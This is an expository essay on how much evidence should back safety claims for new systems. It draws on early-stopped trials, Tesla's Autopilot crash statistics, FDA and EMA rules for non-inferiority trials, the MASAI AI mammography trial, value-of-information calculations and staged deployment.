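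The number of events mattered most. The factor was 0.37 for stopped trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more. Once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference. If these averages applied, a ratio of 0.2 in a stopped trial with fewer than 200 events would correspond to about 0.54 in trials that ran on. Even the mildest factor, 0.88, would remove the 10% system's whole advantage.

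These factors may be too severe, because removing the trials that stopped on good results leaves a less favourable set for comparison. When Bassler and colleagues put the stopped trials back into the pool, the average factor was 0.85 instead of 0.71, though each stopped trial was then partly compared with itself. Korn and colleagues reviewed cancer trials that stopped early and found that the results seldom changed much with further follow-up. In a simulation, Freidlin and Korn found little exaggeration when the true effect was large. Bassler and colleagues replied that nobody running a trial knows whether the true effect is large. Their reply seems the stronger point here, because a developer can't use the size of an early result to prove that the result isn't exaggerated.

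### Risk subsidy

A safety advantage can be real and precisely measured, yet come from something other than the system being evaluated. Koopman and Widen call this *risk subsidy*. Their example is the hypothetical fleet whose entire 10% advantage came from automatic emergency braking.

As an invented example, suppose the braking alone multiplied deaths by 0.85 and the computer driver multiplied them by 1.06. The combined ratio would be 0.90, so the cars would look 10% safer even though the computer drove 6% worse than a person would in the same car. If the overall ratio were 0.2 with the same braking, the computer driver's ratio would be about 0.24, still a 76% reduction. Braking could account for the entire 80% reduction only if it prevented 80% of deaths by itself. Comparing the automated cars with equally well-equipped cars driven by people would separate the two effects.

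Koopman and Widen cited Goodall for an 11% increase in crashes with an automation feature on. The original paper does not support that increase, which would have been a real case of risk subsidy. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) studied Tesla's published crash rates for Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision. From July 2018 to March 2021, cars on Autopilot had on average 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas using only active safety features such as emergency braking. But 93% of the Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of the miles driven with only active safety features, and crashes were about twice as frequent per mile on other roads. After Goodall corrected for road type, Autopilot's average advantage was 10%, though its crash rate was higher in two of the 11 quarters.

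The 11% comes from a separate correction for age. Few Tesla owners are young, and adjusting to the ages of US drivers in general raised the crash rates by about that much, with Autopilot on or off. Koopman and Widen also report that cars using Autopilot were much safer than the US fleet, but Goodall could not compare them with the general public because Tesla's definition of a crash was unclear. These data are not an example of risk subsidy, though it is still reasonable to check for it.

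### Tesla's changed comparison

Until January 2023, Tesla compared Autopilot with two categories of driving without it, one with active safety features and one without. It then replaced these with a single category and revised its past figures (Goodall, 2024, *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*). For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot, 48.8 with active safety features only and 102.2 with neither. Its revised figures were 21.6 on Autopilot and 101.6 without it.

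Autopilot's apparent advantage in that quarter was therefore 51% over active safety features in the original report and 79% over all other driving in the revised one. The earlier correction for road type reduces the 51% to 22%.

The revised rate for the new category should have been close to the old figure for active safety features, because Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking by default at the start of every drive. A survey of cars at dealers' service departments also found 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on. Yet the revised rate was close to the old figure for cars without any of these features, and it was higher than both old figures in eight of 11 quarters.

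Tesla said it made the revision because it had found events in which no airbag or other active restraint deployed, events it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. Those corrections could account for small changes, such as an average fall of 3.6% in the Autopilot rate, but they do not explain why the combined group looks so much like cars without active safety features. Goodall suggested that Tesla might define the use of active safety features differently or might have left out some crashes, and concluded that nobody could tell without more information from the company.

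Those figures end in December 2023 and cover cars with a supervising driver. Tesla has since started a robotaxi service, but in January 2026 a spokesperson for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said there was not enough data on it "to draw any conclusions" (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

### From a claimed advantage to a measured one

The 79% comes from records of real crashes, but nobody outside Tesla can repeat the calculation. The company published miles per crash without the number of crashes or the total miles, so an outsider can't work out a standard error, or tell whether an 80% reduction should shrink to 77% or to 18%. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required manufacturers to report certain crashes, but the order did not cover automated mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from those reports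 alone. Settling the matter would require raw data on both crashes and mileage, along with the road type, the severity of each crash and the software version.

Before seeing the results, the developer should also specify which human drivers, roads, vehicle equipment and kinds of crash will count in the baseline, and the date or mileage at which it will run the analysis. It then can't switch to a more flattering comparison group or wait for a good quarter before publishing, which would work much like stopping a trial early. Direct evidence that committing in advance reduces exaggeration is fairly weak. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* compared publicly registered medical trials with unregistered ones. The unregistered trials had odds ratios 0.85 times as high on average, which suggests larger claimed benefits, but the interval ran from 0.67 to 1.08, so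 the result is also consistent with no difference.

Someone without a stake in the result should then do the analysis. Henry Liu, an engineering professor who runs a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had not seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" of automated vehicle safety. Liu also wanted experiments that control for weather and road conditions. These could test both the size of a developer's claimed advantage and the developer's explanation for it.

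Even when someone independent of the developer reports a large safety improvement, others need access to the data to check it. In January 2017, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reported that crashes serious enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after the company added Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. The consultancy Quality Control Systems sued the government for the underlying data and repeated the analysis. In *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, it reported problems with the mileage records and concluded that the regulator's finding was "not well-founded".

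## Non-inferiority trials and the evidence a small difference requires

Some developers claim only that a new system does about as well as existing practice but costs less, has fewer side effects or takes less of a specialist's time. Drug companies often make this kind of claim and usually test it in a *non-inferiority trial*. The aim is to show that the new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than a set amount, the *non-inferiority margin*.

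Researchers run non-inferiority trials mainly for ethical reasons. If one drug already prevents strokes, they can't give half their patients a placebo to test another, so they give that half the existing drug. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US guidance on the subject, is mostly about using this comparison to show that the new drug works at all, so a drug can pass even if it is less effective than the existing one.

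### Setting the margin

The FDA illustrates the method with ximelagatran, a blood thinner that researchers tested against warfarin in patients whose irregular heartbeat made them prone to strokes.

The calculation starts with warfarin's effect, which six trials published between 1989 and 1993 had measured against a placebo. Together they gave a rate ratio of 0.36 for strokes and other clots, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.53. The FDA used the cautious end of that interval and assumed that warfarin prevents at least 47% of these events. Patients on a drug that did nothing would then have about 1.90 times as many events as patients on warfarin (1/0.527). This ratio, called *M1*, represents the whole effect of the existing treatment. If a trial comparing a new drug with warfarin rules out a ratio of 1.90 or more, the new drug must have some effect.

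A new drug must do more than show some effect when the alternative prevents half of all strokes, so regulators also set *M2*, the largest loss of effect they consider clinically acceptable. They wanted ximelagatran to keep at least half of warfarin's effect. Halving the effect on the logarithmic scale means taking the square root of 1.90, so M2 was about 1.38.

The SPORTIF V trial gave a rate ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. To pass, the trial had to show that ximelagatran kept at least half of warfarin's effect, which required the whole interval to be below 1.38. The upper end was above even 1.90, so the trial hadn't shown that ximelagatran had any effect. Yet the interval included 1, so the developer could have truthfully announced that there was no significant difference between the drugs. A small trial can nearly always produce that result, which is why regulators want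 an explicit margin.

Tenecteplase, which dissolves clots after a heart attack, passed the same kind of test. The margin for the ratio of deaths was 1.14, and the upper limit from the trial was 1.10.

Suppose the developer of the 10% system ran a randomised trial with two equal groups and wanted an 80% chance of success. Proving that the system is better than existing practice would take about 2,800 injuries across both groups. Proving only that it is less than 10% worse would take about 780, because that claim is weaker. A car that had passed only the easier test would not have met a standard that allows no such margin, such as positive risk balance.

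### How faults can help a treatment pass

Suppose a third of the patients in each group of a trial end up taking the other group's drug. If the true rate ratio is *r*, the new drug's group now has two-thirds of its patients at rate *r* and one-third at rate 1, and the old drug's group has the reverse. The measured ratio is

(2*r* + 1) / (*r* + 2).

| True rate ratio | Measured rate ratio |
|---|---|
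| 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 1.14 |

Switching pushes every ratio towards 1. A developer whose system really cuts harm by 80% would measure a cut of only 36%, and so has a strong reason to prevent switching. But switching helps the developer of a drug that causes 50% more strokes than warfarin. With 1,000 strokes in the trial and no switching, the interval for that drug would run from about 1.32 to 1.70, and the drug would fail against warfarin's margin of 1.38. With switching, the interval would run from about 1.01 to 1.29, and the drug would pass.

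Missed doses have a similar effect, as does a third treatment, taken by patients in both groups, that does much the same thing. The FDA also lists loosely applied entry criteria, poor measurement and patients who drop out, and warns that researchers usually can't correct for such faults afterwards. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) similarly warns that even unsystematic faults can bias the result by an unknown amount.

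So a regulator has more reason to ask for evidence about a trial's conduct when the developer claims only that its system is about as good as the existing one. Records of who took which drug and how researchers identified the strokes help to show whether the drugs really had similar effects or the trial failed to detect a difference. When a randomised trial has found a large benefit, the same records mostly help to show whether the true benefit was even larger.

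Not every fault works this way. If researchers miss a third of the strokes in both groups, a true ratio of 1.5 is still 1.5 on average, but the confidence interval widens, which makes non-inferiority harder to show. If the margin is an absolute difference in stroke rates instead of a ratio, the missed strokes shrink the difference and make non-inferiority easier to show. Counting events unrelated to either drug pulls the ratio toward 1. If the true numbers are 100 and 150, and researchers add 100 irrelevant events to each group, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

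Faults that affect the two groups differently can bias the result in either direction. Doctors who know which patients are on the new drug may look harder for strokes in that group, making the drug look worse, or may give those patients better care, making it look better.

A bias towards no difference is harmless if the new treatment is truly better, because the bias understates the benefit and a finding of non-inferiority is still correct. But nobody knows whether the treatment is better when planning the trial. EMA therefore expects developers to choose their methods as if the new treatment were slightly worse, because a false finding of non-inferiority is more likely in that case.

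### Evidence from outside the trial

When two drugs give similar results in a trial, either both work or neither does. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities unless it has *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect a difference between treatments if one exists. US rules have required drug companies to address this ambiguity since 1985.

In depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain, even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. A non-inferiority trial in one of these conditions may therefore provide very little evidence that the new drug works, because the existing drug might not have beaten a placebo in that trial.

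The problem can arise even when the outcome is death, as it does with aspirin. Between 1974 and 1980, researchers published six large trials of aspirin after a heart attack. In five of them, patients on aspirin had a lower death rate, with ratios between 0.70 and 0.83. In the largest, with about 4,500 patients, their death rate was 12% higher. The pooled ratio is 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. Because that interval includes 1, aspirin may have no benefit. There is therefore no usable M1, and matching aspirin can't prove that a new drug prevents deaths. The FDA doesn't allow a developer to leave out the largest trial just because it disagrees with the rest.

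A trial that shows the new treatment is better avoids this difficulty. EMA notes that a superiority comparison doesn't require assay sensitivity or any assumption about how well the old treatment works, because a treatment that beats the old one must be effective whether the old one works or does nothing. This is probably the clearest case of a measured advantage reducing the need for other evidence. But it depends on randomisation, and a comparison between a robotaxi fleet and ordinary drivers isn't randomised.

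The margin also depends on the *constancy assumption*, that the existing treatment works as well now as it did in the old trials. If a disease used to kill 80% of patients on a placebo and 60% on the standard drug, a developer could set M1 at 20 percentage points. But if better general care has since reduced those figures to 20% and 15%, the standard drug now saves only 5 patients in 100, and ruling out a shortfall of 20 points would not show that the new drug is better than a placebo.

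The ratio is 0.75 in both periods, so a margin expressed as a ratio would still be valid. Regulators switched to ratios for clot-dissolving drugs because death rates among untreated patients were falling. Before the switch, the trial of reteplase had to rule out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 percentage points or more compared with an older drug. That limit was half of a cautious estimate of the older drug's benefit. Later trials, including the one for tenecteplase, used ratios. But ratios can change too. Researchers tested ACE inhibitors for heart failure before beta blockers became standard treatment, and the FDA doesn't know whether ACE inhibitors still help as much in patients who take both.

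As in Cornfield's argument about smoking, a very large effect can make up for weak evidence, in this case the historical evidence that the old treatment works. Nobody ran placebo-controlled trials of antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia, but in one set of records from 1929 to 1941, 41% of untreated patients died, compared with 17% of those who took sulfonamides. Later antibiotics did better still. The FDA accepts a margin of about 10 percentage points for deaths based on such records, although they are old and not from randomised trials. It would not accept a 15-point margin for a disease with cure rates of 40% untreated and 55% treated, because a change in how doctors define the disease could easily produce a gap of that size.

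Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by adding a placebo group, which lets them check directly whether the old drug works in their trial. This is sometimes ethical when a disease is brief or progresses slowly, because patients can switch to a real treatment before they suffer lasting harm.

### Which patients and which effect to analyse

Researchers must decide how to handle patients who stopped taking their drug or switched to the other one. An *intention-to-treat* analysis counts all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to. In the switching example, that gives a ratio of 1.14 for the drug that causes 50% more strokes. A *per-protocol* analysis leaves out patients who didn't follow the trial's rules. That would bring the ratio back to 1.5 if those patients were otherwise typical, but patients who stop taking a drug are often doing badly on it. Leaving them out makes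 the groups less comparable, which can bias the result in either direction.

Statisticians traditionally regarded the per-protocol analysis as the more cautious choice for a non-inferiority trial. Mendolia and Brandau (2025), in *The future of per protocol set analyses in non-inferiority trials*, described a late-stage trial whose planners had not included a per-protocol analysis and weren't sure whether regulators would require one. In a draft dated the following month, the EMA mostly settles the matter by telling developers to include all randomised patients, with a few exceptions, and generally to avoid per-protocol sets.

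Regulators now want developers to specify an *estimand*, an exact definition of the effect that the trial should estimate. It covers the patients, the treatments, the outcome, how the difference is summarised, and how to handle events such as stopping or switching drugs. The *treatment policy* strategy uses each patient's outcome regardless of such events. Lynggaard (2024), quoting international guidance, points out that this causes much the same problem in a non-inferiority trial as intention-to-treat. The *hypothetical* strategy estimates what would have happened without the event. In the example, its target is 1.5 instead of 1.14, but it requires a model of results that nobody observed.

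EMA rules out the treatment policy strategy for patients who switch to the other drug in the trial. Extra medication is a harder case because, if doctors would normally prescribe it alongside either drug, its effects are arguably part of what patients will experience. But counting those effects could make a weaker drug appear non-inferior because more of the patients taking it needed the extra medication. The industry federation EFPIA had asked whether developers would need two estimands for the same outcome. EMA's draft answer is that they will usually need one primary estimand, with supplementary ones for important questions the primary estimand doesn't address.

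### Losing ground over successive comparisons

A drug that passes a non-inferiority trial may become the standard treatment, and the developer of the next drug may then test against it. Suppose the original drug saves 100 lives, and each new drug keeps at least 80% of the effect of the one before. The first replacement could save as few as 80, the next 64 and the third about 51. Every drug would have passed its trial, but nearly half the original benefit would be gone. Statisticians call this *biocreep*. If each drug had to keep only half of the previous drug's effect, the third could save as few as 12 or 13.

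These are worst cases. A drug exactly at the margin has only about a 2.5% chance of passing a well-run trial, so three such drugs in a row are very unlikely to pass. Drugs with smaller losses are more likely to pass. If a trial is large enough to give an equally good drug an 80% chance of passing, a drug that is worse by half the margin has about a 29% chance. If three successive drugs each kept 90% of the previous drug's effect, 73% of the original benefit would remain. Poor trial conduct would raise the chance of passing each trial.

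The obvious protection is to keep comparing new treatments with the best one. The EMA says the best available treatment is usually the comparator of most interest when a developer wants to show that its drug is about as effective as an existing one, or no riskier. The FDA requires a comparator with a well-defined effect, and says the most obvious choice is a drug with its own placebo-controlled trials. A drug approved only through a non-inferiority trial might have no placebo-controlled trials. The same loss can occur when developers compare each AI model only with the one before it.

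### The European draft and the US guidance

EMA wrote its draft to replace two guidelines from 2000 and 2005. Public consultation closed on 31 May 2026. EMA still listed the text as a draft in August and does not appear to have published a final version since. The FDA's 2016 guidance is final but not binding, and it covers only whether a drug works. The EMA draft also covers trials meant to show a drug is no riskier than an alternative.

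The EMA wants developers to set out in advance how they will assess assay sensitivity. If there is no placebo group, they should compare the trial with earlier ones on who took part, how patients on the old drug fared, how common protocol violations were and how much data is missing. Large differences from the earlier trials may mean that the original margin no longer applies, especially if the result was close to it. The FDA also accepts that M1 may have to be reduced after the trial.

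EMA separates two reasons for choosing a margin. The statistical justification uses the old trials to ensure that the new drug is better than nothing. The clinical justification explains why patients could accept the loss of effect that the margin allows, which a percentage alone can't do. EMA notes that a large loss isn't necessarily acceptable just because the old drug has a very large effect. The FDA is more pragmatic, and often accepts a loss of up to half the old drug's effect in trials of heart drugs, partly because a stricter margin would make the trials too large to run. EMA tells developers not to choose a margin just because they can achieve it, and to admit when a feasible trial can't answer the question. EMA's position is more logical, since the difficulty of recruiting patients doesn't affect how many extra deaths are tolerable. But it may mean that some useful drugs never get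 a trial that regulators will accept.

EMA's example uses a symptom score. The old drug improves the score by 13 points more than a placebo, with an interval from 10 to 16. M1 is therefore 10, and a developer that wants to preserve 60% of the effect gets a margin of 4. In the new trial, the new drug does 5 points better than the old one, with an interval from −1 to 11. Because −1 is above −4, the new drug passes.

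Adding the two results suggests that the new drug is 18 points better than a placebo. The uncertainty depends on how statisticians combine the standard errors, which are 1.53 for the old trials and 3.06 for the new one. The *fixed margin* method in effect adds them to get 4.59, so the interval runs from 9.0 to 27.0. The *synthesis* method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, 3.42, so the interval runs from 11.3 to 24.7. The wider interval allows a little for the possibility that the old drug works less well than it used to. The FDA prefers the fixed margin method for showing that a drug works at all, but accepts synthesis for showing that it keeps enough of the old drug's effect. The EMA might also accept synthesis for showing that a drug works at all, with a good justification.

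EMA also asks developers to repeat the analysis under different assumptions about missing data, both for the case where the new treatment is better and the case where it is worse, and to concentrate on whichever case is more likely to produce a false pass. It advises against filling in missing results from the same distribution for both groups in the main analysis, because this makes the groups look more alike.

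The agencies differ most sharply over whether some other advantage can justify a wider margin for a drug. The FDA allows this for advantages such as fewer serious side effects or better tolerability. The EMA draft does not let developers use assumed advantages this way when planning a trial. If the trial confirms an advantage, it can count in the drug's favor later, when EMA weighs benefits against risks. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because in one passage the FDA refers to a drug that has been "shown to have some important advantage".

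The FDA has also let other evidence compensate for a weak result. Researchers compared Xeloda, a chemotherapy pill, with an injected treatment for advanced bowel cancer. They could document only a small benefit from the injected treatment, so M1 was a ratio of 1.09. In one trial, patients on Xeloda died at the same rate as those on the injected treatment, but the upper end of the interval was 1.18, so the drug failed even against M1. In another, the ratio was 0.92 and the upper end was about 1.09.

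The FDA wanted evidence that Xeloda kept at least half of that benefit. Under the synthesis method, the better trial ruled out a loss of more than 39%, but the other ruled out only a loss of more than 90%. The FDA relaxed its criterion because there were two trials. It also noted that tumours responded more often to Xeloda, and that Xeloda is chemically very similar to the main drug in the injected treatment. The chemical similarity mattered because the death counts had not fully settled the question, as they would have if Xeloda had cut deaths by 80%.

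### AI-supported mammography

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested a system in which AI software assigns each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helps them find suspicious areas. Earlier research suggested that this could save radiologists' time, so it could be worth adopting even if it were only about as accurate as the standard method.

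Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and analyzed all but 19. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the confidence interval for the rate ratio had to stay below 1.20. At the standard group's rate, a 20% increase would mean one more interval cancer for about every 2,800 women.

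*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI system narrowly passed the non-inferiority test. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. With 84 cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end of the interval would have been about 1.21 and the system would have failed.

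ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is the best single estimate, but the data also fit an 18% increase. It is much like the imaginary 10% system, whose interval ran from 0.72 to 1.11. The headline of epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) is closer to what the trial showed.

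Interval cancers are also a fairly imprecise measure of how well people or software read the images, because some tumours grow after the screening and nobody could have seen them. These tumours should be about equally common in both groups, so they push the ratio towards 1, like the irrelevant events in the stroke example. Suppose they made up half of the interval cancers in the standard group. An 18% increase in all interval cancers would then mean that the AI system missed about 36% more visible cancers. The total still matters most to the women, but a trial would be easier to pass if a larger share of the cancers were undetectable.

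The trial detected some differences between the groups, which is evidence of assay sensitivity. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, the figures were 71.1% and 60%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, larger or of more aggressive types.

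The higher detection rate is less independent of the main result than it seems. Based on the reported percentages, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its detection rate would still have been about 78%, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. Some of the additional cancers were probably dangerous tumours that radiologists would otherwise have caught later. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, and the trial can't yet separate the two.

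Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider adopting AI-supported screening. That seems reasonable if the purpose is to save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers. A health service that wanted proof of fewer interval cancers would need a far larger trial. If the true reduction is 12%, the trial would need about 1,900 interval cancers, roughly 11 times as many as in MASAI, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

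## What more evidence is worth and what delay costs

Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change a decision. A trial large enough to prove that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers by 12% would be expensive and might not be worth running, because a health service that wants to save radiologists' time would probably use the software whether the true reduction was 12% or 2%. It would choose differently only if the trial showed that the software missed many more cancers. Waiting for more evidence also prolongs the harm that existing practice does to people.

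### The value of knowing the truth

Suppose a regulator expects a system to prevent 80 of every 100 injuries but is very unsure of that number, and could learn the true number before deciding whether to allow the system. The system probably does some good, in which case the regulator gains nothing from learning the number because it would have allowed the system anyway. The information helps only if it shows that the system causes extra injuries, which the regulator can then prevent by refusing the system. The value of the information is therefore the probability that the system causes extra injuries multiplied by the average number it would cause in that case.

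Health economists call this the *expected value of perfect information*. If the regulator's belief about the number of injuries prevented follows a normal curve with a positive mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the value is

*s* × L(*m*/*s*), where L(*z*) = φ(*z*) − *z*(1 − Φ(*z*)).

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and 1 − Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve beyond it. L is the *unit normal loss function*. The blog Healthcare Economist gives a version with an extra multiplier that converts units of health into money.

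The value of perfect information falls quickly as *m* grows relative to *s*. It is about 0.351*s* when *m* is a tenth of *s*, and about 0.0085*s*, roughly a fortieth as much, when *m* is twice *s*. The table uses an *s* of 40 injuries throughout, which represents a lot of doubt.

| Injuries the system is expected to prevent, per 100 | Chance that it does harm | Value of perfect information, in injuries per 100 |
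|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 14 |
| 10 | 40% | 11.5 |
| 40 | 16% | 3.3 |
| 80 | 2% | 0.34 |

(The normal curve gives the 80% system some chance of preventing more than 100 injuries out of 100, which is impossible, but only the part of the curve below zero affects the result.)

With this much doubt, the 10% system has a 60% chance of being an improvement, which is far short of statistical significance. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) objects to using significance for such decisions because a decision-maker needs the probability that a hypothesis is true given the data, which a P value doesn't provide. *Bayesian value-of-information analysis*, which Claxton wrote with others, bases the choice of treatment on expected benefit and treats the need for more research as a separate question. On that view, a regulator could allow the 10% system now and still pay for a study of it. But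 the two questions are hard to separate if allowing the system makes the study harder to run, as has often happened with drugs.

### The price of a month

Suppose that existing practice injures 100 people a month and that the regulator's decision will stand for ten years. Each month of waiting leads to 80 more expected injuries for the 80% system and 10 more for the 10% system. If the regulator could learn the exact truth by waiting, it would be worth waiting about two weeks for the 80% system and more than five years for the 10% system. The difference is so large because, for the 80% system, delay causes more injuries and the information is less valuable.

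No real study gives perfect information. Evidence about the 10% system would help a regulator most, but it is also the hardest to get by counting deaths, because proving a 10% cut in road deaths would take about 44 billion miles of driving. This is a practical reason to ask that developer for other evidence, such as test records or a comparison with equally well-equipped cars, which could reduce the doubt within months.

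The calculation is reliable only if *s* includes every reason the claim might be wrong. In the imaginary trial of the 80% system, chance alone would give an *s* of about 5 injuries. The expected benefit would then be 16 standard deviations above zero, and further evidence would look worthless. But suppose there is also a 1 in 20 chance that the developer's comparison is badly flawed and the system really injures 150 people for every 100 under existing practice. Perfect information would then be worth 2.5 injuries per 100, about seven times the figure in the table, and would justify a wait of about four months. Counting more crashes wouldn't reveal the flaw, but an independent check of the baseline might, and it could take only a few weeks.

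### The Enemy of Good

The best-known estimate of the lives lost by waiting is *The Enemy of Good*, the 2017 RAND study behind Kalra and Groves's case for releasing self-driving cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers. They compared that policy with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, their model covered 500 scenarios for how the cars would be introduced, how widely people would adopt them and how they would improve. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the main results. Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, it saved more in every combination that Kalra and Groves tried, in some cases by over half a million lives.

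Most of that half million can't come from the initial 10%. The US had about 35,200 road deaths in 2015, a figure RAND quotes. If automated cars had replaced every human driver overnight, a 10% cut would have saved about 3,500 people a year, or 106,000 over 30 years. The larger totals depend on the cars improving faster because they are already on the road. Kalra's RAND commentary from the year before went further, mentioning an argument for allowing cars that were not yet as safe as human drivers if using them would improve them quickly enough.

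Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can measure the net benefit when the decision has to be made. They expected that even a careful comparison would probably not show conclusively that deaths had fallen in the first several years of use. If so, a regulator would have to release cars when someone believes they are 10% safer, without knowing whether they are. With the uncertainty assumed in the table, such cars would have a 40% chance of being more dangerous than human drivers. Koopman and Widen also point to the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018, well before a death would have been expected at human death rates.

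They also object that if developers release immature cars to improve them, today's road users face extra danger for the benefit of future ones, and that benefit may never arrive. Kalra and Groves combine the two groups in their totals.

The RAND study estimated the lives lost by waiting for a better car, but a regulator that asks for records or further trials is waiting to learn more about the same car. The lives lost per month of delay may be the same, but the study's model takes the original 10% as given, so it leaves out the possibility that more evidence would show that figure to be wrong. The study is therefore a good argument against demanding near perfection, but a much weaker one for releasing a car because its developer says it is slightly safer.

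### Releasing first and checking later

So far the regulator has had to decide once, for ten years, but many releases are easier to reverse. Suppose instead that the regulator learns the truth after one year, whichever policy it chooses. The next table shows the average number of injuries prevented over the ten years under four policies, with *s* still at 40.

| Policy | 80% system | 10% system |
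|---|---|---|
| Release permanently now | 9,600 | 1,200 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 8,680 | 2,320 |
| Release to 5% of users for a year, then decide | 8,720 | 2,320 |
| Release to everyone now, withdraw after a year if harmful | 9,640 | 2,440 |

For the 10% system, a permanent release prevents only about half as many injuries as waiting, because the regulator cannot withdraw the system if it turns out to be harmful. For the 80% system, making the release permanent barely reduces the number of injuries it prevents.

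The third policy is a form of *staged deployment*, in which a developer starts small and expands as evidence arrives. For the 10% system, it looks no better than waiting in the table, but waiting often yields no evidence, because the evidence comes only from use. If the system is bad, starting with 5% of users also limits the first year's damage to a twentieth of what a full release would cause, though it yields only a twentieth of the data. For the 80% system, a year at 5% allows nearly as many avoidable injuries as a year without release. A large and well-supported advantage is therefore a good reason to expand quickly.

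The last policy does best in both columns, but only if the regulator withdraws a harmful system. For the 10% system, it beats waiting a year only if withdrawal comes within about 22 months. Some releases can't be withdrawn at all. For example, a developer can't recall an AI model's weights after publishing them. Cars are easier to take off the road or fix with a software update, but Koopman and Widen write that the US regulator has commonly pursued a recall only after many complaints, and sometimes only after several reports of harm. They add that the regulator has been experimenting with immediate crash reports and rapid recalls for automated driving software.

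### What a large effect earns a drug developer

Under US drug law, a drug with a large early advantage mainly gets more attention from the FDA. A company can ask the agency to name its drug a *breakthrough therapy* if the disease is serious and preliminary clinical evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. FDA's *Breakthrough Therapy* explains that "substantial" depends on both the size of the effect and the importance of the outcome, and that the early evidence should generally show a clear advantage. If the FDA agrees, the company gets more meetings with the agency, including with senior reviewers, and help designing efficient trials, such as ones that give fewer patients the treatment that looks worse.

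In the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, Congress wrote that nothing in the section alters the standards of evidence for approval, so a drug designated under it must still meet them. That seems wise, since designation relies on early results, which are often exaggerated.

A large effect in a finished trial can be a reason not to run a second one. In June 2026 the FDA issued a new draft of its general guidance on proving that a drug works. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes how the normal expectation has changed from two good trials to one good trial plus supporting evidence, such as results for related drugs. The weaker the supporting evidence, the more persuasive the trial has to be. If a well-run trial shows a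 substantial fall in deaths, a second trial may be unethical because half its patients would have to go without the drug.

The draft also ties the threshold for statistical significance to how likely the drug was to work before the trial. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of passing one that doesn't. About 3% of the drugs that pass will be useless if half of the drugs tested work, and about 22% will be if only one in ten works. The FDA may therefore want stronger results for a drug that seemed unlikely to work, and may accept weaker ones for a drug it already had good reason to expect would work.

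For comparisons with people outside the trial, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) keeps much the same conditions as ICH E10, including a very large effect. It also calls for two groups that are very similar in their characteristics and other treatments. FDA adds that a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit.

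### Accelerated approval

*Accelerated approval* works more like the last row of the table. For a serious disease, the FDA can approve a drug based on its effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company can usually postpone proof that patients live longer or feel better. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) says that the trials before approval are generally smaller or shorter, so they may provide less information about rare or delayed harms. The company still has to prove the effect on the surrogate to the ordinary standard, show that the expected benefits outweigh the risks and follow the manufacturing rules.

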